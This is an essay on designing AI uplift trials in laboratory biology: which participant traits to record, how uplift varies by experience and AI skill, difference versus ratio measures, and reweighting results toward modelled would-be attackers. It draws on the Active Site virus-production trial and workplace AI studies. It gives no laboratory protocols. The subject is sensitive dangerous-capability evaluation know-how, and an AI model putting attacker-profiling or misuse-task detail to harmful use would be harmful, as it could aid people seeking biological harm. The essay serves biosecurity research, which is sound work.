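# Which participant traits AI uplift trials should record, and how to measure them

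## Why measured uplift depends on who takes part

An AI uplift trial measures how much access to an AI system improves people's performance at a task. Researchers randomly assign participants to use either an AI system plus the internet (the AI arm) or the internet alone (the internet-only arm), then compare the share who succeed in each arm. The uplift is the gap between those shares, which researchers state either as a difference in percentage points or as a ratio. The tasks come from fields where AI might help somebody do serious harm, such as laboratory biology. The participants are volunteers, often students, but risk analysts want to know about would-be attackers, whom no trial enrols.

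Because chance alone decides who receives the AI in a randomized trial, the two arms resemble each other on average in education, dexterity, patience and every other trait, including traits that nobody recorded. If the AI arm then succeeds more often than luck would explain, the AI is the reason. Degtiar and Rose (2023), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, call this internal validity, meaning that the estimate is unbiased for the population that the participants represent. Randomizing who receives the AI does not ensure external validity, which is whether the estimate also holds for some other population.

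According to Degtiar and Rose, a trial's average can mislead about people outside the trial when those more likely to enrol also tend to benefit more, or less, from the treatment. Who enrols would hardly matter if AI helped everyone equally, but there are reasons to doubt that it does. Someone who knows some biology may gain more than a complete beginner because they can spot a wrong answer the beginner would follow, or gain less because they already know most of what the AI can offer. The net effect of prior knowledge on uplift therefore has to be measured.

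### The Active Site trial

The largest public trial of AI assistance for novices in laboratory biology ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It was organised by Active Site, a research nonprofit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, reports the results. Over eight weeks, 153 novices worked alone in up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks modelled the laboratory side of building a virus from a known genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. The 77 people in the AI arm could use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off, while the 76 in the other arm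 could use only the internet. Neither arm received a protocol or any training in laboratory technique except in safety.

Four people in the AI arm (5.2%) and five in the internet-only arm (6.6%) completed the core sequence, a difference of −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −9.9 to 6.9). Active Site notes that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can swing the result. Two more completions in the AI arm would have put it ahead. The AI arm did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in cell culture (68.8% against 55.3%), although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

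Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model, after the fact, that pools all five tasks. They estimate that AI multiplies success at a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and success at the whole core sequence by 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). Both intervals include 1, the value for no effect, and the data are consistent with anything from a modest reduction in success to somewhat more than a doubling.

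The study behind these numbers recruited adults in greater Boston who were available for its full length and had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in mammalian cell culture, molecular cloning or qPCR (a method of measuring genetic material). Of those who joined, 81% were undergraduates, half came from biological fields, and about a third came from other sciences, engineering or mathematics. None reported having a doctorate. The results therefore can't show whether someone with five years of lab experience would have gained more or less from the same models.

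The label "novice" does not specify who took part either. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of biology tasks done on a computer, also enrolled novices, identified by their self-reported backgrounds. Ten came from subjects such as English, philosophy and political science. Another 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. The ten answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, while the programmers typically did one long coding task each. So if uplift differed between the two groups, readers could not tell whether the participants or the tasks caused the difference.

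### Predictors, effect modifiers and confounders

A covariate is any recorded characteristic of a participant, such as age, highest degree or hours spent in a laboratory, whether or not it affects the results. Three other terms describe what a characteristic does, and confusing them leads researchers to record the wrong things.

A predictor is a covariate that forecasts success. Suppose patient people succeed 30% of the time with the internet alone and 40% with AI, while impatient people succeed 10% of the time with the internet alone and 20% with AI. Patience is a strong predictor, but AI raises the success rate of both groups by ten percentage points.

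A covariate is an effect modifier if the uplift differs across its levels. Suppose that practised AI users and newcomers both succeed 20% of the time with the internet alone, but with AI the practised users reach 40% and the newcomers 25%. AI familiarity doesn't predict success in the internet-only arm, yet the uplift is 20 percentage points for practised users and 5 for newcomers. A research team that picked its covariates by asking who tends to do well at laboratory work would miss AI familiarity. It is also a mistake to assume that every trait that predicts success changes the uplift. In the Active Site trial, nonverbal reasoning predicted success at cell culture, but there was no sign that it altered the benefit of AI.

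Confounding is a separate problem that arises when the treatment and the outcome share an uncontrolled common cause (Igelström, Craig and colleagues, 2022, *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*). If people chose whether to use AI, keen students might both choose it and succeed more often, and the effect of their keenness would be mistaken for an effect of the AI. Random assignment stops keenness from influencing who gets AI, but the arms can still differ by chance. In the Active Site trial, 12 people in the AI arm and 3 in the internet-only arm had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. The margin of error allows for such chance differences, and an analyst can also adjust for them.

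Randomization protects only the comparison between a trial's arms from confounding. A comparison of heavy and light AI users within the AI arm, for example, can still be confounded. A participant may send hundreds of messages because the work is going badly, which would make the AI look useless or even harmful.

This matters for effect modifiers too, because trials don't randomize traits such as education. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, gives the example of a government programme whose effect on recycling depends on childhood deprivation, which also affects schooling. An analyst who looks only at schooling will find that the programme works differently for well and poorly educated people, because schooling is a proxy for deprivation. That difference will disappear once the analyst accounts for deprivation.

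Uplift trials could easily have the same problem. A biology degree might be associated with higher uplift only because most graduates have taken practical classes. A stand-in like this is usable for forecasting as long as it tracks the real modifier equally well among attackers. If the attackers earned their degrees without taking practical classes, the stand-in fails, and an analyst who knows only that they have degrees will not find out.

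### Difference or ratio

In the patience example above, patience is an effect modifier if uplift is measured as a ratio, but not if it is measured as a difference. AI added ten percentage points to both groups' success rates, which doubled the rate for impatient participants (10% to 20%) but raised it by only a third for patient ones (30% to 40%).

Sometimes the two measures even disagree about who gains more. Take an invented trial with beginners and trained people:

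| Participants | Internet-only arm | AI arm | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 5% | 10% | 5 points | 2.0 |
| Trained people | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.5 |

The same success rates with and without AI can correctly show that AI helps beginners most or that it helps trained people most, depending on whether uplift is measured as a ratio or a difference. AI doubles the success rate among beginners, a larger proportional increase than among trained people. But it adds twenty successes for every hundred trained people who try, compared with five for every hundred beginners.

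The example generalizes. People of kind x succeed at rate p₀(x) with the internet alone and at rate p₁(x) with AI. If AI adds the same amount d to everybody's rate, the ratio p₁(x)/p₀(x) is 1 + d/p₀(x), which shrinks as the starting rate rises. If AI multiplies everybody's rate by the same factor r, the difference p₁(x) − p₀(x) is (r − 1) · p₀(x), which grows with the starting rate. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) illustrates both cases. So whenever AI has any effect, a trait that shifts the starting rate must modify the uplift on at least one of the two scales. Igelström and colleagues state this rule for traits that themselves cause the outcome.

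Calling a trait an effect modifier is therefore incomplete without naming the scale. *Reweighting the RCT for generalization* (2022) points out that the traits that matter for applying a result elsewhere can also change with the scale. Predictors are worth recording too, because a trait that shifts the starting rate without changing the difference will change the ratio.

The difference is usually the more direct quantity for estimating risk, because multiplying it by the number of people who try gives the number of extra successes. Bulbulia reports that it is also the recommended scale for most policy questions. A ratio can give impossible results when applied to a new population. Multiplying by 1.42 adds about 4 points to an unaided success rate of 10% and 21 points to a rate of 50%, but it turns 80% into 114%. Ratios stay popular partly because they seem easy to reuse, since an analyst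 with a private estimate of attackers' unaided success rate can multiply it by the ratio from a trial. *Learning about treatment effects in a new target population* (2022), which works out how to carry ratios from a trial to another population, calls the assumption this requires "fairly strong", even when the analyst takes people's covariates into account. The safest practice is to publish the success rate in each arm for each kind of participant, so that readers can compute whichever measure they need.

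### From participants to attackers

When effect modifiers are distributed differently among participants and the people of interest, the trial's average effect "is not directly applicable" to those people, in the words of Robertson, Steingrimsson and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating subgroup effects in generalizability and transportability analyses*. The remedy is reweighting. The analyst takes the uplift of each kind of participant and averages it in the proportions expected among attackers:

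**U(attackers) = Σₓ u(x) · q(x)**

Here x is a kind of person, u(x) = p₁(x) − p₀(x) is the uplift among participants of that kind, and q(x) is the share of attackers who are of that kind. The symbol Σₓ says to add up over all kinds. The trial's own average has the same form, except that the weights are s(x), the share of participants of each kind. Subtracting one from the other gives the error that an analyst makes by applying the trial average to attackers unchanged:

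**U(attackers) − U(trial) = Σₓ u(x) · [q(x) − s(x)]**

The error is zero if u(x) is the same for everyone, or if attackers and participants have the same mix of traits. It grows when the kinds of people AI helps unusually much or unusually little are more common among attackers than among participants.

Averaging ratios with the same weights, however, gives the wrong answer. The analyst has to average the success rates within each arm first, then divide: [Σₓ p₁(x) · q(x)] / [Σₓ p₀(x) · q(x)]. For an even mix of the invented beginners and trained people, this gives 1.56, whereas averaging their two ratios gives 1.75.

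A "kind of person" in this formula is a combination of traits, because a single trait will often be too coarse. *Transporting Subgroup Analyses of Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mehrotra, Westreich and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical blood-pressure drug that does not work in smokers. Many of the women in the trial smoke, so the drug appears to do little for women, and a clinic whose female patients rarely smoke wrongly withholds it from them. Splitting the results by sex made the clinic's decision worse, because the apparent difference between the sexes was due to smoking. In an uplift trial, a breakdown by degree alone could mislead in the same way if graduates in the trial and graduates among attackers differ in laboratory practice.

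The formula gives the right answer only if, among other conditions, researchers have measured, in both groups, every trait that modifies the uplift and differs between participants and attackers. They need not measure a trait that changes the uplift but is equally common in the two groups, or one that differs between the groups but doesn't change the uplift, as *Causal inference methods for combining randomized trials and observational studies* (2020) makes explicit. Formally, among people with the same measured traits, the average uplift must be the same inside and outside the trial. Robertson and colleagues call this kind of condition untestable, since nobody observes how people outside the trial would have done. Analysts have to argue for it from what they know about the task.

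The requirement "in both groups" is hard to meet when one group is attackers, because nobody can survey them. The shares q(x) come from an attacker profile, a modelled description of would-be attackers by training, experience, AI skill and time. For some traits, the people who write the profile will have little evidence. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* (2020) addresses the equivalent problem in medicine. Ordinary reweighting fails when the shares are unknown, so the fallback is to try a range of plausible values for them and see how much the answer changes.

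That fallback works only if the trial recorded the trait for its participants. This is a good reason to record traits whose frequency among attackers is unknown. An analyst can vary q(x) years later, but cannot go back and ask 153 people how much laboratory work they had done before they enrolled.

Reweighting is also limited to correcting for differences between people. It assumes that attackers would have the same AI, task and working conditions as the participants. The AI has changed since the trial, so even perfect reweighting of the 2025 results would estimate uplift only for attackers using 2025 models. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the Active Site transcripts and found that the mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, which may explain part of the low uplift. The older models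 were also much less robust to poorly written prompts, which suggests that the importance of traits such as prompting skill may change between model generations.

The remaining condition is overlap, which means that every kind of person in the attacker profile must also be present in both arms of the trial. If a kind is missing, the trial provides no u(x) for it to put into the sum. Igelström and colleagues distinguish gaps that the design makes inevitable from gaps that arise by chance. The Active Site trial has an inevitable gap, because its two-week limit on laboratory experience excluded experienced people. If the attacker profile includes such people, weighting cannot fill the gap, and the analyst must either assume that experience does not change the uplift or extrapolate.

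The more traits a trial measures, the more combinations of traits will be missing from its sample by chance, so measuring every modifier makes overlap harder to achieve. Four traits with three levels each make 81 combinations. If 153 participants were spread evenly across them, each combination would have fewer than two people, or about one per arm.

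## Choosing which traits to record

A trial team has two good reasons to keep its list of traits short. Questions take up participants' time, and each additional trait that analysts test makes a false effect modifier more likely. If they test twenty irrelevant traits at the usual 5% level, on average one will appear to change the uplift by chance.

### Three questions for each candidate trait

The earlier formula for the error in applying a trial's average to attackers already contains a selection rule, because a trait adds to the error only if it changes the uplift and differs between the two groups. To correct the error, the analyst also needs some idea of how common the trait is among attackers. So the team should ask of each candidate:

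1. Could it change how much AI helps?
2. Is it likely to differ between participants and attackers?
3. Can an analyst estimate it for attackers?

Earlier trials can help show whether a trait changes how much people benefit from AI, but most are too small to rule a trait out, so the team should also be able to explain how the trait would change that benefit. For example, it would be enough to say that people with laboratory practice notice when the AI names the wrong reagent. The claim that conscientious people do better at everything is insufficient because it only makes conscientiousness a predictor of performance.

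Whether participants differ from attackers depends mostly on recruitment. If a trial advertises at universities, its participants will differ from almost any attacker profile in age and education. If an eligibility rule holds a trait nearly constant, as the Active Site trial's two-week limit did for laboratory experience, recording the trait shows how large the gap is, but closing the gap requires recruiting different people.

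A trait can stay on the list even if nobody can estimate it well for attackers. In the earlier invented example, uplift was 20 percentage points for practised AI users and 5 for newcomers. If no other trait matters, an analyst who knows nothing about attackers' AI skill can still say that their average uplift is between 5 and 20 points. If the people who write the attacker profile will commit to saying that at least half of attackers are practised users, the range narrows to between 12.5 and 20. For a trait like perfectionism, it is hard to imagine what evidence would narrow the range.

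| Trait | Could it change how much AI helps? | Likely to differ from attackers? | Can an analyst estimate it for attackers? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory hours | Yes, in either direction | Yes, if the trial recruits novices | Roughly, from training and jobs | Core |
| Degrees | Mainly as a stand-in for knowledge | Yes, since most volunteers are students | Yes, more easily than most traits | Core |
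| Protocol experience (procedures like those in the task) | Yes, probably more than total hours | Yes | Only in broad bands | Core, in the same question as hours |
| AI familiarity | Yes | Probably, and the gap may change quickly | Poorly, so try a range | Core |
| Time budget | Yes, since AI can save time | Yes, since the trial sets the hours | Roughly, as scenarios | Core |
| General reasoning ability | Possibly | Probably | Hardly at all | Optional |
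| Age | Mainly as a stand-in for experience and AI use | Yes | Often | Optional, for description |
| Perfectionism | Only through a speculative route | Unknown | No | Leave out |

Degrees are in the core set mostly because of the last question. A degree is one of the few facts that a profile writer is likely to know about a would-be attacker, although it doesn't itself help anyone spot bad advice. AI familiarity, by contrast, is hard to estimate for attackers but could directly change the uplift.

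The time budget is partly a feature of the trial, because everyone gets the same number of hours. But whether participants could have given more or less time also matters. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues estimate that the AI arm succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner than the internet-only arm, so a shorter or longer trial might have measured a different gap in success.

Reasoning ability is harder to decide on. It predicted success at cell culture, and the Active Site participants who took the reasoning test averaged about 115 on a scale where the general population averages 100. But no one will find out how attackers would score. Perfectionism has the same problem, and the case for recording it is weaker. A perfectionist might check the AI's answers more carefully, but Hong and colleagues measured the trait with an eight-item questionnaire and did not include it in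 their published subgroup analyses.

### Does AI replace skill or require it?

The entries about experience are the hardest in the table, because two plausible accounts of how AI helps lead to opposite predictions. AI may replace missing skill, in which case beginners gain most, since a beginner who can't plan an experiment can ask for a plan that an expert could have written anyway. Or using AI may require skill, because somebody has to ask the right question, recognise a wrong answer and act on a right one. Experienced people would then gain most, while beginners would get less from the same tool or make mistakes by following its advice.

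A simple model shows when each account should hold. Suppose that the AI's advice on some step is right with probability a, and that a user with the right advice completes the step. A user with wrong advice notices and repairs it with probability c. Without AI, the user would complete the step with probability s. The uplift on that step is then:

**u = a + (1 − a) · c − s**

Experience raises both c and s, which pull in opposite directions. Experienced people gain more than beginners if:

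**(1 − a) · (c for experienced − c for beginners) > (s for experienced − s for beginners)**

For experienced people to gain more from the AI than beginners, the AI must be wrong fairly often, and experience must help people catch its errors much more than it helps them do the step alone. Suppose beginners complete an unfamiliar step unaided 10% of the time and catch 10% of the AI's errors, while experienced people complete it 20% of the time and catch 70%. If the AI is right 60% of the time, beginners gain 54 percentage points and experienced people gain 68. If the AI is right 95% of the time, beginners gain 85.5 points and experienced people gain 78.5.

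So more accurate AI should shift the advantage towards beginners, and a finding about who gains most may not hold for the next generation of AI. The model leaves out manual skill, though. Laboratory users also have to carry out the advice, and someone with poor sterile technique can ruin a cell culture while following perfect instructions. This favours experienced people however accurate the AI becomes.

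Who gains most from AI can also depend on the length of the task. A project might have ten steps, each of which must succeed on the first attempt. Suppose AI raises a beginner's chance on each step from 50% to 70%, and a trained person's from 80% to 90%. The beginner gains twice as much per step. But the beginner's chance of finishing the project rises only from 0.1% to 2.8%, while the trained person's rises from 10.7% to 34.9%. The beginner gains about 3 percentage points and the trained person about 24, although the beginner's chance is multiplied by far more (29 versus 3.2). Beginners could therefore gain most in a trial of short tasks, even if the same AI would add many more successes among trained people on a long project.

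### What workplace and business trials found

Most of the evidence on who gains from AI comes from ordinary work. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether the gains differ by education in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* They recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina and randomly gave some of them an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Participants read several sources about an invented business problem, then answered an email from their boss with a diagnosis and a solution. The task needed no specialist knowledge, and the experiment took 21 minutes on average.

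AI raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations in the less educated group and by 0.83 in the more educated group, shrinking the gap between them from 0.55 to 0.14. This is expected if AI replaces missing skill, but the chat logs also contained signs of the other mechanism. The more educated participants used the assistant somewhat more effectively, for instance by writing more detailed prompts, which helps explain why the gap did not close completely.

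Cruces and colleagues also summarise the workplace studies, most of which also found that AI helped weaker performers more. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents as an AI assistant was introduced. On average, the agents resolved 15% more issues per hour. Novices and less skilled agents resolved roughly 30% to 34% more, while the most experienced agents barely changed. In an experiment by Noy and Zhang with 444 college-educated professionals, ChatGPT improved work quality by about 0.45 standard deviations, and people who had started out weaker gained more. In a study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), AI raised performance by about 43% among those who had initially performed worse and by 17% among those in the top half.

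The same gain is a larger percentage of a low starting score than of a high one. But for the two halves of the consultants to have gained equal amounts, the top half's starting scores would have had to be about two and a half times the bottom half's, which seems unlikely among people hired by the same firm. The most experienced support agents' gain was close to zero, which is small on any scale.

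The opposite pattern is less common. Otis and colleagues gave entrepreneurs in Kenya an AI business assistant and, according to Cruces and colleagues, found no significant average effect on revenues or profits. That average combined gains among entrepreneurs who had already been doing well with losses among those who had been doing badly. The error-catching model would predict this for open-ended advice, because an owner has to judge which suggestions suit the business and then carry them out, and bad suggestions cost money. Roldan likewise found that AI helped stronger debaters more in a university competition.

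Studies of software developers have found both results. Cui and colleagues ran three field experiments with 4,867 developers and found larger gains among less experienced developers. Daniotti and colleagues used data on more than 160,000 developers and found the gains concentrated among experienced ones. If the developers in the second study chose whether to use AI, confounding may explain some of the disagreement.

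One trial at BCG resembles an uplift trial more closely than the others because it gave people tasks outside their own skills. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues randomly assigned consultants to either ChatGPT, running GPT-4, or a control condition with public resources such as the programming forum Stack Overflow. Both groups had 20 minutes of training in their assigned tools. Each consultant then received two of three 90-minute data-science tasks, all designed to be too hard for ChatGPT to solve alone. The AI group scored 49 percentage points higher on the coding task, 20 points higher on statistics and 17 on prediction.

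Consultants who had AI and some coding skill did as well as professional data scientists on the coding and statistics tasks. This comparison can't show that coding experience increased the benefit of AI, because the uplift also depends on how well equally skilled consultants did without it. Also, only 487 of the 986 consultants in the trial submitted work. If the decision to submit depended on both skill and access to AI, the people left in the two groups may no longer be comparable.

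Skill with AI may matter separately from education and experience. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had 179 Texas A&M University students, most of them engineers, teach themselves about large language models for at least three hours a day over three days. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, while others could use anything except language models. AI raised performance on average. Students' "AI Interaction Competence", their ability to get useful answers out of an AI, filter them and verify them, predicted who gained, but their grades and prior knowledge did not. Students low in this competence gained little or even did worse with AI.

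That result is a good reason to record AI familiarity, but only a rough guide to its effect. The students rated their own competence. They were also using language models to study language models, so their skill with the tool is hard to separate from their interest in the subject. The AI group had to give up every other resource, whereas the AI arm of an uplift trial keeps the internet, so someone who struggles with AI loses less because they can go back to a search engine.

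Task type may explain much of the disagreement in this evidence. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) concludes that less skilled users gain most when a task is clearly specified, but that the advantage tends to shift to more skilled users as tasks get more complicated and have no single right answer. AI can replace skill on well-defined tasks because it is more often right on them and its errors are easier to see.

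### What carries over to misuse tasks

The workplace evidence shows that AI's effect can differ greatly between users, and can even be positive for some and negative for others. It also suggests which traits are worth recording, but an analyst cannot infer from it how much any trait changes uplift in biology, or even in which direction.

Findings from workplace studies may not carry over to uplift trials, partly because the tasks differ. A 20-minute email task earns partial credit, whereas someone who completes nine of ten laboratory steps may have no usable result. A weak performer in a workplace is also not necessarily a novice. Every consultant in the BCG upskilling trial had at least a bachelor's degree, and even the least skilled support agent had been hired for the job. Office workers also rarely ask for things that an AI refuses to provide. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song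 and colleagues, 2026) adds that malicious tasks involve obscured methods, and that the concern is the worst case for determined people rather than the average improvement for typical users. It concludes that findings from benign tasks "do not readily generalize".

The Active Site trial offers some direct laboratory evidence that checking matters. Hong and colleagues report that the models frequently produced wrong sequences and reagents in the molecular cloning task. The AI arm submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet-only arm but requested the correct materials at a similar rate, which fits the idea that these novices couldn't recognise the AI's mistakes. The AI arm did better in cell culture, where participants obtained usable step-by-step instructions. Because every participant was a novice, the trial can't show whether trained people would have caught the errors.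 Trials that give experts and students the same biology tasks test this more directly.

For now, a team should record both laboratory experience and AI familiarity, and plan to test for an effect in either direction. A team that tests only whether beginners gain most could miss the more worrying result that AI adds more successes among people who already have some skill.

### What existing guidance asks for

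*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contains the most detailed list. It sets out 33 guidelines, the last of which names the data that a team should collect before randomization:

- age, education and experience
- previous use of AI tools, AI literacy and attitudes to AI
- competence in the subject, both self-reported and measured on a task
- self-efficacy (confidence in one's own abilities) and motivation
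- technical set-up

The guideline calls AI literacy and domain expertise "the strongest expected moderators of AI effects". It cites no trial to support this expectation, and workplace evidence is mixed on whether expertise increases or reduces AI's effects. Other guidelines in the set recommend defining the study population by the same two traits, reporting how well enrolled participants match the population they represent, and randomizing separately within levels of each trait.

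This is useful as a checklist, but it leaves most of the measurement problem unsolved because it does not supply questions or specify how finely to divide the answers. Its baseline list also omits how much time a person could devote to the task, which an attacker profile needs. The framework is also new, and according to its limitations section, nobody has yet piloted it or shown that following it improves research.

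In their harmful capability uplift framework, Vaccaro and colleagues say teams should specify in advance, and where possible manipulate, the factors most likely to increase uplift, including participants' familiarity with the model or training in its use. Manipulating familiarity gives better evidence of its effect than recording it. If a team randomly assigns half the AI arm to extra training in prompting, any difference between the halves beyond chance is due to the training, whereas a difference between people who arrived with different habits could have many causes. But a few hours of training may not reproduce the effect of years of use, so the team still needs to record what people could do when they arrived.

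Vaccaro and colleagues also use the ratio as their main measure of uplift. When nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, and they treat this as a sign that AI has created a new capability. That rule becomes unreliable once analysts divide participants by trait. In the Active Site trial, 6.6% of the internet-only arm completed the core tasks. At that rate, a subgroup of ten people from that arm would have no successes about half the time, and a single success in the matching AI subgroup would then make the ratio infinite.

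The third source is STREAM, a standard for reporting evaluations of dangerous AI capabilities. Its first version, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), is limited to chemical and biological benchmarks, in which a model answers a fixed set of questions. It states that it does not cover all the details that uplift studies may need to report, but an appendix gives several pages of preliminary guidance on those studies, based on interviews with people who had run them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* says that STREAM "explicitly excludes" randomized trials of this kind, which fairly describes the scored standard but not the whole document.

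So a team can't claim that its uplift trial complies with STREAM, but it can follow the appendix. The appendix provisionally recommends stating what "novice" meant in practice, explaining how recruitment worked, and describing participants' age, education, previous chemical or biological experience and previous AI experience. Several interviewees also found it helpful to collect cognitive or behavioural measures. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that uplift could depend on many user characteristics and that "we do not yet understand these dependencies fully".

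### A core set and an optional set

All three documents name AI experience, and two of them also name education and subject experience. Adding time gives a core set that any trial can afford:

| Core trait | What to record | Participant time |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on laboratory experience | Total hours, plus how often and how recently the person has used each technique in the trial | 2–3 minutes |
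| Education | Highest qualification, field and practical courses | 1 minute |
| AI familiarity | How often the person uses AI, which tools and for what kinds of work | 1–2 minutes |
| Time | Hours per week and number of weeks the person could give to such a project | 1 minute |

Recording these traits takes each participant five to seven minutes in total. Software can log the hours participants actually spend during the trial, which adds nothing to that time. For trials done entirely on a computer, the laboratory question should cover whatever practical skill the task needs, such as programming.

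The optional measures are mostly tests, which take much longer:

| Optional measure | Main reason to include it | Participant time |
|---|---|---|
| Work-sample test of a basic technique | Checks what people say about their laboratory skill | 30–60 minutes |
| Subject-knowledge test | Separates knowledge from degrees | 30 minutes |
| Short practical test of AI use | Checks what people say about their AI skill | 15–30 minutes |
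| Reasoning test | Forecasts success, which can make the uplift estimate more precise | 20–30 minutes |
| Attitudes to AI (12 items) | May explain why some people barely use it | 2 minutes |
| Self-efficacy (8 items) | May explain who gives up | 1–2 minutes |
| Age | Describes the sample | A few seconds |

The time for the knowledge test comes from Anand and Idan, who allowed 30 minutes for 15 multiple-choice questions. The item counts for attitudes and self-efficacy come from the Active Site trial's questionnaires. The other times are rough estimates, which a pilot should check.

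*Principles and Guidelines* recommends that every trial measure competence on a task before randomization. This is reasonable for a long trial, since the four tests together take about one and a half to two and a half hours, less than 2% of the 156 hours that the Active Site trial scheduled for each participant. In an experiment as short as the Argentine one, a single 30-minute test would more than double the time required of participants and might drive away the least patient. A team with room for only one test should choose the one that checks its weakest core answer. In a laboratory trial, that is probably the work-sample test, because people who have followed a procedure once under supervision may give the same answer on a form as people who can do it alone.

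## Recording hands-on laboratory experience

Total hours alone are a poor measure of laboratory experience. Suppose two people have each spent 300 hours in a laboratory, one growing human cells and the other mixing solutions and washing glassware. In a trial of cell culture, the first is experienced and the second is close to a beginner, but a form that records only total hours would put them in the same group. Hours also only roughly indicate how much someone did, because a student in a practical class may share a bench with two classmates and mostly watch.

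The skills that people pick up at the bench also take very different amounts of time to learn. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, sort them roughly like this:

| Skill | Time to acquire |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as pipetting and sterile work | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Running a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
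| Recognising common failures, such as contamination | Weeks to months |
| Adjusting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

Scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, estimated these times from their roughly 60 years of combined laboratory experience, without timing any learners. Still, the order is plausible, and it bears on the error-catching model in the previous section. Someone who has just learned to pipette can carry out the AI's advice but may not notice when the advice has ruined an experiment. Noticing takes longer to learn, probably because a person has to see a technique go wrong several times first.

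### Five things to ask

A trial team can get a much better picture by asking about five things:

- hours of hands-on work, as a rough measure of general exposure
- which techniques the person has used, since experience with one may not help much with another
- how many times they have completed each technique, which is closer to skill than time spent in the room
- how recently they last did it, because people forget
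- how much supervision they had

Supervision is the item that teams are most likely to leave out. If the SecureBio estimates are right, people learn more in 40 supervised hours than in 40 hours of working things out alone. But someone who has only followed a supervisor's instructions hasn't shown that they can manage without one, and most uplift trials require participants to work unsupervised.

The one-page form below covers all five. The last three questions repeat for each technique the participant has tried. A team should replace the listed techniques with those in its own trial.

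| Item | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | About how many hours of biology laboratory work have you done with your own hands? Leave out computer work and watching others. | 0; 1–20; 21–80; 81–400; 401–2,000; more than 2,000 |
| Techniques | Which of these have you tried yourself? | Pipetting small volumes; cell culture; molecular cloning; transfection (putting DNA into cells); qPCR; none |
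| Completed runs | How many times have you done it from start to finish and got a usable result? | 0; 1–2; 3–10; 11–50; more than 50 |
| Recency | When did you last do it? | Within the past year; 1–3 years ago; more than 3 years ago |
| Supervision | How much help did you have on your most independent run? | Somebody guided each step; I worked alone but could ask somebody; I had nobody to ask |

The bands for hours correspond to periods of work that people remember and that attacker profiles might mention. Eighty hours is two weeks of full-time work, 400 is ten weeks (a long summer placement) and 2,000 is about a year. Finer bands would add false precision, because few people can recall whether they spent 150 or 200 hours at a bench, and nobody will know this about an attacker.

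As an example, take an invented third-year biology student who has had a 36-hour practical course and then an eight-week summer placement at 30 hours a week. That makes 276 hours, so she ticks 81–400. Her other answers are:

| Technique | Completed runs | Last done | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | More than 50 | Within the past year | Nobody to ask |
| Cell culture | 3–10 | Within the past year | Guided at each step |
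| Molecular cloning | 1–2 | 1–3 years ago | Guided at each step |
| Transfection | Not tried | – | – |
| qPCR | 11–50 | Within the past year | Could ask somebody |

A participant might have enough laboratory hours to look fairly experienced but be nearly a beginner at the core tasks of the Active Site trial, because she spent most of those hours on pipetting and qPCR.

These answers have too many combinations for most analyses, so the team should decide before the trial how to merge them. One scheme has three levels for each technique. "None" means no usable result yet. "Independent" means at least three completed runs, including at least one without step-by-step guidance. "Guided" covers everyone in between. The student is independent in pipetting and qPCR, guided in cell culture and cloning, and at the "none" level in transfection. To allow for forgetting, an analyst can move people down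 a level if their last run was more than three years ago and see whether the results change. The cut-offs are a matter of judgement, which is a reason to keep the original answers too.

### What BIO-EXP recorded

Hong and colleagues measured experience in the Active Site trial with a survey scale called BIO-EXP. It gives each participant a score from 0 to 6 for each of five techniques, which match the trial's five tasks, and adds them into a total from 0 to 30. The averages were:

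| Technique | Internet-only arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Cell culture | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Molecular cloning | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Transfection and virus production | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| qPCR | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Total | 4.4 | 5.0 |

Pipetting accounts for just over half of the total in both arms, while the three techniques behind the core tasks add very little to it. At least half of the participants in each arm scored zero in cell culture and in cloning, and at least three-quarters in each arm scored zero in transfection.

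The note to the published scores explains only that higher means more experience, so a reader of the paper can't tell whether a 2 in pipetting stands for two lessons or two months. Active Site registered an appendix separately from the paper, but a team that uses a scale like this should print the questions next to the scores.

The scale also doesn't fully match the trial's two-week entry rule, which covers cell culture, cloning and qPCR but not pipetting or transfection. In principle, someone could score 12 points, the full 6 each for pipetting and transfection, without any experience in the three techniques the rule covers.

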